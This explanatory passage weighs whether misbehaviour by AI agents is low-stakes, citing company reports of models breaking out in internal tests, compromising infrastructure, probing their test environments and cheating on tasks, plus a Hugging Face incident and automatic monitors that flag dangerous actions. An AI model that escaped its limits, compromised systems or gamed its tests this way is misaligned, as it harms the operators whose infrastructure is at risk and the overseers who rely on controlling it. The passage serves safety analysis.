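The companies' reports offer some support for the view that the stakes are low. The break-outs happened in internal tests with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. It considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and notes that its most recent model stopped once it identified its target as real. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its public product. It also reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it.

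One commenter on Christiano's proposal goes further and thinks that existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem, and that the remaining danger is sudden and irreversible harm.

OpenAI's account also supports the opposite view. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and says that models are becoming capable enough to allow a real loss of control. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes, among others, the view that minor cheating is a sign of worse to come where more is at stake. The training that rewarded OpenAI's agents for probing their test environment is an example of how this could happen.

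Much of the disagreement is about whether safeguards make harmful actions rarer or limit the damage they can do. Making harmful actions 100 times rarer cuts the expected harm by a factor of 100, but a company that then runs 100 times as many agents cancels that reduction, and the worst that one agent can do stays the same. A monitor that blocks actions before they take effect can also lower the damage if it catches the most harmful ones. OpenAI found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident.

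The answer also depends on the deployment. If a user reads every draft a model writes, one bad draft does little harm. A coding agent with backups and no network access can do somewhat more damage. An agent with passwords to live systems can do far more in a single step, and hundreds of agents that share what they find can do more still. Gray Swan's rate doesn't reflect these differences, because it is the share of runs with cheating and not a measure of the harm done in each.
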